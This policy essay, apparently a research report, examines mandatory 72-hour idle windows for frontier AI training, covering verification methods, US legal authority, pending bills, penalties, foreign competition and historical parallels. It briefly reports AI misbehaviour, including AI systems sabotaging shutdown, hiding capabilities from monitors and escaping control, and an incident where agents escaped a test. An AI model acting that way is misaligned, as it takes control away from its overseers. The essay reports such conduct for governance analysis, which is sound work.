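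Satellite and thermal images can be taken without the site's permission. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a thermal image gives a rough measure of its power use. It might reveal that a site was running when it should have been switched off. Under the example rule, it would prove very little, because inference produces heat too. Images are most useful for sites that inspectors can't enter, such as those in another country.

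They can also help inspectors look for sites that a company hasn't declared. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, argues that the compute needed for large-scale AI is detectable. Scher and Thiergart are less confident about finding secret data centers and would track the chips instead, since so few companies make them.

Inspectors could compare the chips they find with chipmakers' sales records. If the records show that a developer bought 300,000 chips but inspectors can find only 280,000, the developer would have to explain where the other 20,000 went. The comparison would need to include leased and resold chips, or a company could keep a secret site in an affiliate's name.

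Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that could report their approximate location. A server sends a chip a question and times the reply, which can't travel faster than light. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so anyone who stole the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. This method would probably need chips with better security than existing ones.

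Scher and colleagues would search for secret sites by combining purchase records with compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence work and inspections of suspicious sites. This seems excessive for the example rule, because a secret site would cost far more than the extra training was worth. A company would be more likely to rent machines without declaring them, and the cloud provider's invoices should reveal those rentals.

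### Auditors, logs and whistleblowers

A data center's job logs record which programs ran on which machines and for how long. The operator can use these logs to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run, a method Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". A site with 100,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 72-hour window. If inspectors could confirm 98% of them, the remaining 144,000 would allow about 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the European Union's threshold. That is too little for any significant frontier run but enough for smaller experiments.

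An operator can falsify its own log, so inspectors need to check some entries by running the work again. If a share p of the entries is false and the inspector re-runs n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the reported jobs are false, re-running 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a false one, but the chance falls to 26% if 0.1% are false. The method also requires inference to produce the same answer when a job is re-run. This is difficult to achieve, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers it in an appendix.

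Re-running the declared work can show that it could have produced the recorded results, but not that the chips did nothing else. It also requires access to the model and to customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running the work in a data center that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order" between rival countries. Within one country, inspectors could use a few disconnected machines at the company's own site, so that all the data stays there.

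A resident auditor can learn more than any meter can show, but would also see most of the company's secrets. AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as privileged employees so they could confirm that inference served outside customers. An auditor could see which program was running, why someone started it and where the results went. Resident auditing is also the best way to detect reinforcement-learning attempts that a company was saving for later. But a large site may run too many jobs for a small team to examine, particularly if AI agents start most of them, and auditors who spend years at one company may become too trusting.

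Staff could report violations that the auditors missed. AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to check an inference floor if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Scher and Thiergart also expect these methods to work well. If 50 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 92%.

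These numbers are invented, and colleagues' decisions are rarely independent. Employees might not risk their careers to report three days of training, and if AI agents ran the cluster, only a few people might know about it. Still, the method costs little and needs no new technology. The law should protect people who report to the regulator from being fired or sued for breaking confidentiality agreements. Inspectors should also interview some engineers privately after every window, so that nobody stands out for having talked.

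### Making training harder to run

A regulator could also make forbidden training difficult to run. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed the "Compute Pause Button", divide the job into governance, enforcement and verification. They compare it to income tax, where a government sets the rate, employers withhold the money before paying wages, and auditors check the records later. Their equivalents of withholding include limits built into chips, licences that chips need to run, and fixed groups of chips that can exchange data quickly only within the group.

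Controlling the network is probably the most useful of these ideas for an idle window. Large training runs send huge amounts of data between servers at every step, while a model answering questions mostly needs fast connections within a small group of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could recognise frontier training partly by these patterns. A device on the network can measure how much data passes through without reading it, although the pattern may still reveal something about a model's size and design.

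Scher and Thiergart would go further and limit the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another, but the link outside the group is fast enough only for text. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without showing inspectors any code. For a 72-hour idle window, the operator could slow the links between groups and restore them afterwards.

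This would not stop every kind of training. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s could complete 1.3 × 10^22 operations during the window, enough for small experiments. Developers are also learning to train models with much less communication between chips, and some of the largest models may need more than 128 chips to answer a question. The permitted group size would have to change as training methods and models change.

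Chips already measure their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine built-in readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The readings include power, temperature and memory use, and contain no code, data or weights. Its classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy was only 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised work. It wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that involved no training.

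The method is more promising for rented machines than for a company's own. A cloud customer normally can't alter the readings its provider collects, but a developer that owns its chips could invent readings or replay old ones. A chip could prevent this by signing each reading with a secret key, as long as the operator couldn't interfere with the measurement before it was signed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham say the secure measurement and monitoring software this needs does not yet exist.

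A more ambitious plan attaches a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could save part of the chip's memory for comparison with the work the operator declared. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the general design as being at an early stage. It also warns that training and inference may become too similar for rules to depend on the difference.

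Finally, the regulator could keep spare chips busy with a harmless calculation that takes a long time to do but is easy to check. If the calculation used a chip's whole capacity, the chip could not train a model at the same time. But a correct answer proves only that the operator did at least that much work. An operator with undeclared chips, or with faster ones than the inspector believed, could produce the answer and still train.

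Running filler calculations at full power on a one-gigawatt site for 72 hours would cost about $7 million, on the electricity assumptions used earlier for idle costs. Customers would lose the use of the chips, and the steady load might make the power meter less useful as a check. Switching off spare chips would usually be simpler and cheaper, so filler calculations make sense mainly where a sudden drop in demand would disrupt the grid.

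### What is ready now

AI Futures Project says the US government could today require companies to slow frontier development "with essentially no further preparation". Al Ramiah and colleagues say credible mechanisms already exist, though some built into hardware are not ready to use. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research first. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, but many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined cheats.

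Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart's report, so the two papers differ more in emphasis than in evidence. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology, and that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon.

The checks needed depend on who might cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater would be a powerful government with a great deal to gain, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make similarly pessimistic assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*. AI Futures Project mainly considers American companies, which a government can inspect and punish. The example rule is in this easier category, so auditors, logs and chip counts could be enough long before secure chips are available.

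Researchers disagree more about power measurements. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought training would probably be hard to identify from power use if a government was trying to hide it. The 2026 experiments give some reason for optimism, since most disguises failed or wasted a lot of compute. But those experiments used single chips, small groups or simulations, and the researchers devised the disguises themselves. A regulator could install site meters now as supporting evidence, but it shouldn't fine a company based on a meter reading alone.

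### One site over 72 hours

Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers and normally uses half for training and half for inference. In the week before the window, inspectors would check a random sample of servers against the purchase records. They would then ask the operator to run a short training job to confirm that the site meter detects it.

The operator would save its last checkpoint and give the inspectors the step number and a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. The inspectors could keep the fingerprint without seeing the weights. Engineers would then slow the links between groups of 128 chips, and an auditor would check the settings on the network equipment.

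During the 72 hours, the meter and the network devices would run continuously. The power reading would fall sharply if the training chips were unused, but hardly at all if customers used them, so the regulator couldn't set a single expected reading in advance. Auditors on each shift would follow the job log, choose running jobs at random and ask who had started them and where the output was going. They would pay most attention to jobs for the company's own staff, because jobs for outside customers can be checked against a bill and confirmed with the customer.

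When the window ended, training would resume immediately while the inspectors finished their work. They would confirm that the run had restarted from the checkpoint with the same fingerprint and step number. The developer would have to explain any sudden improvement in the model's results soon after the restart, since it might have trained a copy in secret and swapped it in. Over the following weeks, inspectors would re-run about 300 jobs, interview some of the engineers and compare the developer's cloud invoices with its list of declared sites.

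These checks would probably catch a run using tens of thousands of chips, which would have to work across the slowed links, avoid the meter, stay out of the log and stay hidden from anyone willing to report it. Small runs would be much harder to find. The site has about 780 groups of 128 chips, and each could train its own small model without creating a site-wide rhythm. Auditors might find some of these runs in the log, but they could not guarantee that they had found them all.

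The inspectors would be least certain about inference for the company's own use. An engineer could describe a batch of programming problems as a test of a finished model, then use the saved answers for training a month later. Only a later audit of the training data could reveal this. The inspectors should therefore give a size threshold in their certificate, such as "no sign of any run above 2 × 10^22 operations", and state separately that they couldn't verify the purpose of internal inference.

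## Legal authority, penalties and competition abroad

An inspector's certificate matters only if a law requires the company to stop training and penalizes it for continuing. Congress almost certainly has the authority to pass such a law. The president, grid regulators and the states already have some power over data centers, but none of those powers is suited to requiring recurring idle periods.

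### A new statute

Training a commercial model is interstate business, which Congress may regulate. The most expensive legal dispute would be over compensation, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. An operator whose chips had to sit idle would probably claim that the government had taken them.

The closest precedent is an October 1942 order by the War Production Board that closed American gold mines it considered inessential. The Board hoped the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war, and the order lasted until mid-1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners because the government had stopped the mining but had not taken possession of the mines. But in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to pay for losses at a coal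 mine it had seized to prevent a strike. A mandatory idle period looks much more like the gold-mine order, as long as the operator keeps control of the chips. If the law handed the spare chips to a government laboratory, the government would probably have to pay for them.

The gold-mine case arose in wartime, but the Supreme Court has also ruled for the government in peacetime. Landowners near Lake Tahoe sought compensation for a 32-month ban on building, arguing that the government had taken all the value of their land for those months. In 2002 the Court refused to treat those months as a separate piece of property. Courts instead weigh the owner's overall loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the rule. In 1926 the Court upheld a zoning law that cut the value of one owner's land by about 75%. The example rule would stop an operator's training, but not its inference,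 for 3.3% of the year. Companies that financed their sites before the law passed would have the strongest claim, but a year or two of notice would weaken it.

Inspections could also count as a taking of property. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by requiring farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for reasonable inspections that are a condition of a licence or permit, so Congress would be wise to make large developers register and to make inspection a condition of registration. If an owner refuses entry, safety inspectors generally need a warrant, though a neutral inspection schedule is enough to get one. Inspectors checking an idle period should get the warrant before the 72-hour window opens, since a dispute over entry could use up much of that time.

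A developer might also argue that training a language model is speech. A rule that stops all training, regardless of what the model would output, should face a fairly lenient test, but the government would still have to show that the rule serves an important purpose. Delaying training by about a week would be a weak justification. Congress would do better to justify the rule as an aid to inspection and explain why inspectors need training to stop.

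Courts have become less willing to let agencies make major decisions under vague laws, so the statute itself should set the length and frequency of idle periods, who is covered, and how training resumes.

### Powers the president already has

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president put defense orders ahead of other contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defense. AI Futures Project mentions it only in passing, as a way to control the supply of compute. The executive order that made AI developers report training runs above 10^26 operations relied on the Act's power to collect information from industry.

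Ordering companies to stop training is a much bigger step than asking them for information about it. Supporters could point out that the Act's allocation power descends from the wartime laws behind orders like the one that closed the gold mines. But that order was meant to move workers to other mines, while an idle window doesn't redirect chips to any particular use. The Act also restricts the president's control of civilian markets, generally requiring a finding that a material is scarce and essential to defense. A president might use the power once, to direct compute to cyber defense during an attack, but it is a poor basis for stopping training every quarter.

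The penalty for wilfully disobeying an allocation order is also small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Without a statute, the president would have even less legal authority, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, claims that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Export law governs what foreigners may receive, including foreign employees in the United States. It could make a model difficult to offer or work on, but it does not obviously let officials stop an American company from training models domestically.

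### Electricity, permits and tax breaks

Federal grid standards exist to keep the power system reliable, which has little to do with a rule about AI training. Limits on how much electricity a site draws from the grid could enforce idle periods only if the rule required cutting the power, and a site with its own generators could ignore those limits.

Building permits apply only to companies that want to build or expand. New York's freeze, for instance, does not affect existing sites. A permit condition also normally has to relate to something the permit governs, such as noise, water or land use, none of which changes when a company switches chips from inference to training.

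Tax breaks are more promising. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed denying "bonus depreciation" to AI data centers that lack a high green-building rating. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct much of the cost of equipment in the year it starts using it. The law firm King & Spalding describes the proposal in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Congress could make the same tax break conditional on observing idle windows.

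The tax break would be large enough to cover the cost of the idle periods. A one-gigawatt site has roughly $30 billion of computing hardware. Deducting all of it at once, instead of over the usual five-year schedule, is worth about $800 million at a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate. At a site that splits its chips evenly between training and inference, the example rule would cost at most about $130 million a year, or $650 million over five years. Many owners would accept that trade, though tenants would want lower rents for the lost training time. The scheme would be voluntary, since a company that cared more about speed could give up the tax break and keep training.

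### State law

A state could require idle periods at sites within its borders. Regulating training elsewhere would be harder, because courts may strike down state laws that directly control business in other states. A company with sites in several states could defeat the rule at almost no cost by moving its training for three days. The Constitution also bars states, but not Congress, from impairing existing contracts. That gives landlords and tenants another argument against a state rule, although courts often uphold such rules when they serve a significant public purpose.

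Congress may soon decide how far states can regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would forbid new state obligations on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) does not list limits on training among them, so states might still be able to mandate idle periods but not the audits needed to enforce them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors' earlier draft went further and would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how AI models are built. In November Trahan's office outlined a new version that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no bill text by 26 November.

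### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill is a useful model for idle-period rules because it deals with orders, inspections, appeals and fines, although it sets no recurring stop. It covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company if the company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions annually. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

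Four kinds of incident would allow the department to act:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

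The definition of lost control is very broad. Read literally, it includes any case outside structured testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Officials would have to use judgement to avoid intervening over minor faults.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, including stopping inference, cutting off users or shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check its compliance "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review" and report to Congress.

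A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not specify whether that court could suspend an order, although courts normally can.

A judge who suspended a three-day idle window for even a week would cancel it, whoever eventually won the case. An idle-window law would therefore need an extra provision requiring the company to make up the missed idle hours if it loses.

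The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which Lieu's office says it addresses, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and the attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the agents escaped. There is also some doubt about whether the bill covers unreleased models. Its definition of a covered company includes a requirement to offer a system to others, but its definition of a covered system mentions only computing cost.

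The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it does not pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to help because he joins the leadership of a Democratic House in January.

### Other bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to regulating training. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development of a model, including one used only inside the company, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. The department could not use this power to impose idle windows, because they start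 without a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would still provide some provisions useful for an idle-window rule, including tiers based on revenue and on spending over three years. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, could not develop a frontier model without a current registration. The largest would also have to give licensed outside assessors access to their staff, records and systems. Those assessors would have to report at least every six months. They could also inspect quarterly idle windows, although a three-day inspection needs more staff on site.

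Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes outside verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Compulsory shutdown drills would be one way to find such weaknesses. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

Sen. Mark Warner's AI package, released on 21 July, contains no mandatory idle period. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), published by his office, lists bills on AI agents, abusive images, retraining workers, data centers and national security. The data-center bill, S. 5054, would require sites of 25 megawatts or more to publish their water and electricity use every year and to report their backup capacity and how many hours they used it. The backup figures would help a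 regulator find sites that could keep training after losing grid power, but yearly totals could not show what a site did during a particular three-day period. Fines could reach $50,000 a day for negligent failures to report and $100,000 a day for knowing ones. King & Spalding notes that the draft does not specify which federal agency would collect them.

Another of the bills, S. 5061, would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The agency could share advice, but the company would not need its approval or have to fix anything.

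Warner tried to pass a differently named measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent in late September, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Bernie Sanders has gone much further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a department could run idle windows, but the ban would make them largely unnecessary.

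Any of these bills would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said the regulation AI executives were requesting could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

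### What a breach would cost

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that trained through one idle window under the example rule would pay at most $60 million at the higher rate.

A $60 million penalty might deter a small operator. At a one-gigawatt site that splits its chips evenly between training and inference, a window costs about $33 million if nobody uses the spare chips. A company with several such sites would lose more by obeying than by paying the penalty. OpenAI's commitments for 2026 imply that one window would idle about $200 million of its research compute, and the company presumably values its research at more than the compute costs. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026, which would make the penalty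 less than eight hours of revenue.

The table compares the largest fine for one three-day breach, counted as a single violation, with that $200 million. For comparison, it also includes the European Union's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide yearly revenue.

| Penalty | Largest fine for one window | Share of compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $6 million | 3% |
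| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $30 million | 15% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, breach of an emergency order | $60 million | 30% |
| 3% of yearly revenue | $2.1 billion | 1,050% |

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of being caught × fine > gain from training

On these figures, none of the American fines would deter OpenAI, even if inspectors caught every breach. The revenue-based fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 10%. Executives also worry about their reputations and future contracts, so smaller fines may be a stronger deterrent than calculated here. But those worries are weaker if the public sees a breach as a technicality.

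Daily fines could work if they grew with the size of the breach. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $10 million "per violation per day". If a court counted each site separately, training at ten sites for three days could lead to $300 million in fines. The statute should define how violations are counted, or set the fine at several times the market price of the computing used.

Grace periods need even more care. The AI Kill Switch Act excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. S. 5061 would require the Attorney General to give a company seven days to comply before starting enforcement. Both provisions are sensible for a missing report, but under an idle-window law a company could train for the full 72 hours and then claim it had corrected the violation because the window was over.

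Extra idle time may be the best penalty, since it costs large companies more without anyone having to calculate their revenue. Suppose a company that trained through a window had to delete the resulting weights and stop for another nine days. It would gain three days if it escaped detection and lose nine if inspectors caught it. Cheating would, on average, lose the company time once the chance of being caught exceeded one in four. Deletion has a precedent in the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order that the photo-app company Everalbum delete models it had built with users' photos.

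Taking away a company's right to train would hurt it far more than a fine, but officials would hesitate to do that to a leading American developer over three days of work. This penalty should be reserved for repeated or concealed breaches, and there must also be a serious penalty for defying the ban. The FRONTIER Act would charge a large developer only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for working without a current registration.

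Executives might take personal liability more seriously than fines. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and made it a crime, punishable by prison, to knowingly certify false ones. A senior executive could certify after each idle period that no unauthorised training took place. Only a knowingly false certification should be a crime, because an AI agent or a junior engineer might have started a training job without the executive's knowledge. The FRONTIER Act would already make wilful breaches of its emergency orders a crime.

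The AI Kill Switch Act would let the department impose fines after a hearing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud without a jury trial. It left in place an older ruling that allows agencies to fine workplace-safety violations without one, and idle-window breaches resemble those violations more than they resemble fraud. Requiring the Attorney General to sue in court, as the FRONTIER Act does for its reporting rules, would be slower but legally safer.

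### Would training move abroad?

The example rule alone would not give anyone a good reason to abandon an existing site, because its cost of $130 million a year is small compared with the $44 billion cost of building another.

For new sites, however, the rule could decide which of two otherwise similar countries a company chooses. On Epoch AI's power assumptions, $130 million is about 22% of a gigawatt site's yearly electricity bill, so the rule would be equivalent to raising the price of power from about 8.3 to 10.2 cents a kilowatt-hour. Companies might also worry that a government that began with 12 days a year would later demand more.

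Congress could reduce the incentive to move training abroad by applying the rule to American developers wherever they train, including on rented machines. It would have to say so explicitly, because courts otherwise assume that American laws apply only within the United States. The government could also make idle periods a condition of licences to export large numbers of advanced chips. The rule would still not cover foreign developers training abroad on chips they already owned.

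### Competition with China

The usual objection is that China would gain whatever time American companies lost. *Democratic Sen. Takes Aim At Bill To Pause Building Of Data Centers* (Latin Times, 2026) quotes Warner making this objection to Sanders's proposed ban on building data centers: "A data center moratorium simply means China is going to move quicker." It also quotes Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, calling a moratorium "China First". Both men were objecting to an open-ended ban on construction, and both support other rules for AI, but anyone who thinks the race is close could make the same objection to a mandatory idle period.

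The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Much of their progress comes from training models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and from using algorithms that American researchers discovered.

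The year is a rough judgement, and it would be too long if Chinese developers could do more without American models than the group believes. But the example rule leaves a lot of room for error. By the earlier formula, it delays an American company by 7.6 days, or 3 to 6% of the estimated lead. If the company never made up any lost time, which is a pessimistic assumption, the delay over four years of windows would be 48 days, or 20 to 40% of the lead. The loss would be smaller if American delays also slowed China.

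The group also replies that China might adopt similar rules because it too wants AI to be safe, and that the U.S. government could lift the restrictions if China came close to overtaking the United States. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead may give China a better model to steal. The group argues that slowing down while improving security could increase the American lead.

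The security argument is stronger for a long pause than for a three-day window, because repairs of this kind take weeks. But lifting a long pause in time would require good intelligence about Chinese progress and a quick political decision. A three-day window avoids this problem because training resumes automatically.

Some supporters of shutdown controls argue that these controls would help American companies compete. In the press release for Lieu's bill, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that developers who can monitor and stop their agents "will ship faster" and win customers. His argument supports shutdown drills more than idle windows.

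### Reciprocal windows

If China also adopted idle periods, neither it nor the United States would fall behind the other as long as both stopped for the same share of the year. They would have to agree on which sites to cover, what counts as training, and how large an undetected training run they could tolerate. Each would also have to cover the machines its companies rent abroad, or Chinese developers could keep training in Malaysia and American developers in the Gulf.

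Verification would be the hardest part. AI Futures Project expects that the two governments would struggle to agree on auditors. They would also have to deal with "dark compute", chips outside the agreement that nobody monitors. Allowing inference would mean letting a rival's inspectors into working data centers. Switching off designated training sites completely would be simpler, but customers would lose any service those sites provided.

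Short windows limit what a country can gain by cheating. A country that cheated once would gain three days at most, and the other could skip its next window in response. The two governments could learn whether their checks worked before relying on them for a longer pause, when cheating could decide which country led. An American statute could let the president cancel a window after publishing evidence that China had broken the agreement.

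In late 2026 the United States and China were only beginning to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could be useful for mandatory idle periods, because each side would need a quick way to ask why a supposedly idle site was drawing power. As a modest first test, each country could switch off one declared site for six hours while the other monitored its electricity meter.

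## The record of compulsory idle periods in other industries

No AI developer has had to obey an idle-window rule, so the best evidence of how companies would respond comes from other industries. Tuna boats in the eastern Pacific, cement kilns in China and truck drivers in the United States have to stop for set periods. Victorian campaigners wanted a similar rule for the engines in British textile mills. Parliament rejected it, but the dispute concerned a problem that data center inspectors would also face.

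### Stopping the mill engines

The Factory Act of 1833 limited children under 13 to nine hours' work a day in most British textile mills, and young people under 18 to 12 hours. It was meant to protect their health and give the children time for school. The Act also created the first four government inspectors, who had to cover the whole country.

A mill could use its 12 hours between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m., so owners could run the engine for 15 hours and bring in young workers in relays. An inspector who found a 14-year-old at a machine at 7 p.m. could not easily tell when the child had started. The employer kept the records, and a child who contradicted them might lose the job.

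The workers' committees that campaigned for a ten-hour day wanted a simpler rule. They asked Parliament to restrict the "moving power", the steam engine or water wheel that drove every machine in the building. When the main shaft stopped, nobody could spin or weave, whatever was written in the register. Anyone in the street could hear whether the engine was running. The rule would also have shortened the day for adult men, which many of the campaigners wanted but many politicians thought Parliament should not do.

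Parliament continued to limit workers' hours rather than the running time of engines. An Act of 1847 cut the hours of women and young people to ten a day from May 1848, and some owners responded with more elaborate relays, sending workers away for part of the day and calling them back later. A court ruled this legal in February 1850. A new Act that year restricted the work of women and young people to between six in the morning and six in the evening, or seven and seven, with an hour and a half for meals and an early finish on Saturday. This made the rules clearer but lengthened their working day by half an hour. The Act also left out children under 13, so owners could still use them to help the men after the women had gone home.

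On 5 July 1853, John Morgan Cobbett, the MP for Oldham, proposed a bill to limit women, young people and children to ten hours' work on weekdays and seven and a half on Saturdays, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. His constituents had also asked for "a perfect inspection of factories". To achieve this, the bill would have stopped the engine in every factory from 5:30 in the evening until six the next morning, with a similar rule for Saturday. That left eleven and a half hours of power a day, or ten after meal breaks. The engine would have been idle for 52% of each weekday, compared with 3.3% of the year under the example rule.

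Opponents mainly objected that stopping a factory's engine would stop everyone working there. Henry Labouchere, a former minister, called the proposal novel and important because it would restrict the labour of grown men. Another MP said only a few owners broke the law and the 1850 Act worked well because its hours were fixed and certain. John Wilson Patten denied that the Manchester owners were evading the rules at all. Lord Palmerston, the Home Secretary, said the only motive power he proposed to restrict was that of the children.

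The House still let Cobbett introduce the bill, as Karl Marx reported that month in *Layard's Motion. Fight over the Ten-Hour Working Day*, and Hansard's *Minutes* list the first reading of a factories bill the next day. Parliament instead passed Palmerston's version, which did not mention engines but gave children the same 12-hour span as women. Since most mills could not run profitably without women and children, many engines stopped at six anyway, which gave the campaigners much of what they wanted.

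The factory laws also had a version of the maintenance exemption. They let water-powered mills make up some of the time lost to drought or flood. This was fair to owners, who could not control the river, but it gave inspectors more claims to check.

Shorter hours reduced output less than the owners had predicted. In 1844 Robert Gardner voluntarily cut the day at his mill in Preston from 12 hours to 11. A year later he was getting the same amount of cloth at the same cost, according to Leonard Horner, a factory inspector. This result proves little about the industry, because it comes from one employer who volunteered, and part of his mill had sped up its machines by about 2%. But shorter hours did not do much harm to the industry as a whole either. British mills used about 590 million pounds of raw cotton in 1850 and nearly 1.1 billion in 1860, and the number of spindles rose from about 21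 million to 30 million between 1850 and 1861. Demand for cloth explains most of that growth, but the hours laws did not prevent it because owners could still add machines.

Electricity is a data center's moving power, so cutting it would be the modern form of Cobbett's bill. The example rule is closer to the law of 1833, because it forbids one use of the machines and allows others. Parliament's remedy in 1850 was to set the same permitted hours for every protected worker, which ended most disputes about who had started when. Fixed dates and the word "consecutive" similarly prevent most disputes about the timing of an idle window, but they can't show what a busy chip is doing.

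### The tuna closure

The closest current parallel to a mandatory idle period for AI compute is probably the yearly closure of the tuna fishery in the eastern Pacific. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), an international body that manages the fishery, closed it for all of December 2002 because too many boats were chasing yellowfin and bigeye tuna. The closure grew longer over the years, and in July 2017 the members replaced two new limits on the total catch with an extension of the closure from 62 days to 72.

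The tuna fishing closure in the eastern Pacific now lasts 64 days. Members of the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) shortened it in September 2025, as the commission's scientific committee had advised, according to Mongabay's *Countries shorten tuna fishing closure at Pacific summit with few conservation wins* (2025). The current rules, in IATTC's *Conservation Measures for Tropical Tunas in the Eastern Pacific Ocean*, apply to purse seiners that can carry at least 182 tonnes of fish. Purse seiners catch whole schools by drawing a large net around them. Smaller purse seiners are exempt, and large longline vessels have catch limits instead.

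Owners of the larger purse seiners choose one of two idle periods, from 6 August to 8 October or from 9 November to 11 January. They must choose by mid-July, and the vessel keeps that period even if it is sold and changes flag. An idle-window law with staggered dates would need the same provision, or a company could transfer a site to an affiliate whose window had already passed. In the month between the two periods, a rich fishing area west of the Galápagos closes to everyone. Owners of the smallest covered vessels may choose any 64 consecutive days if they give 30 days' notice.

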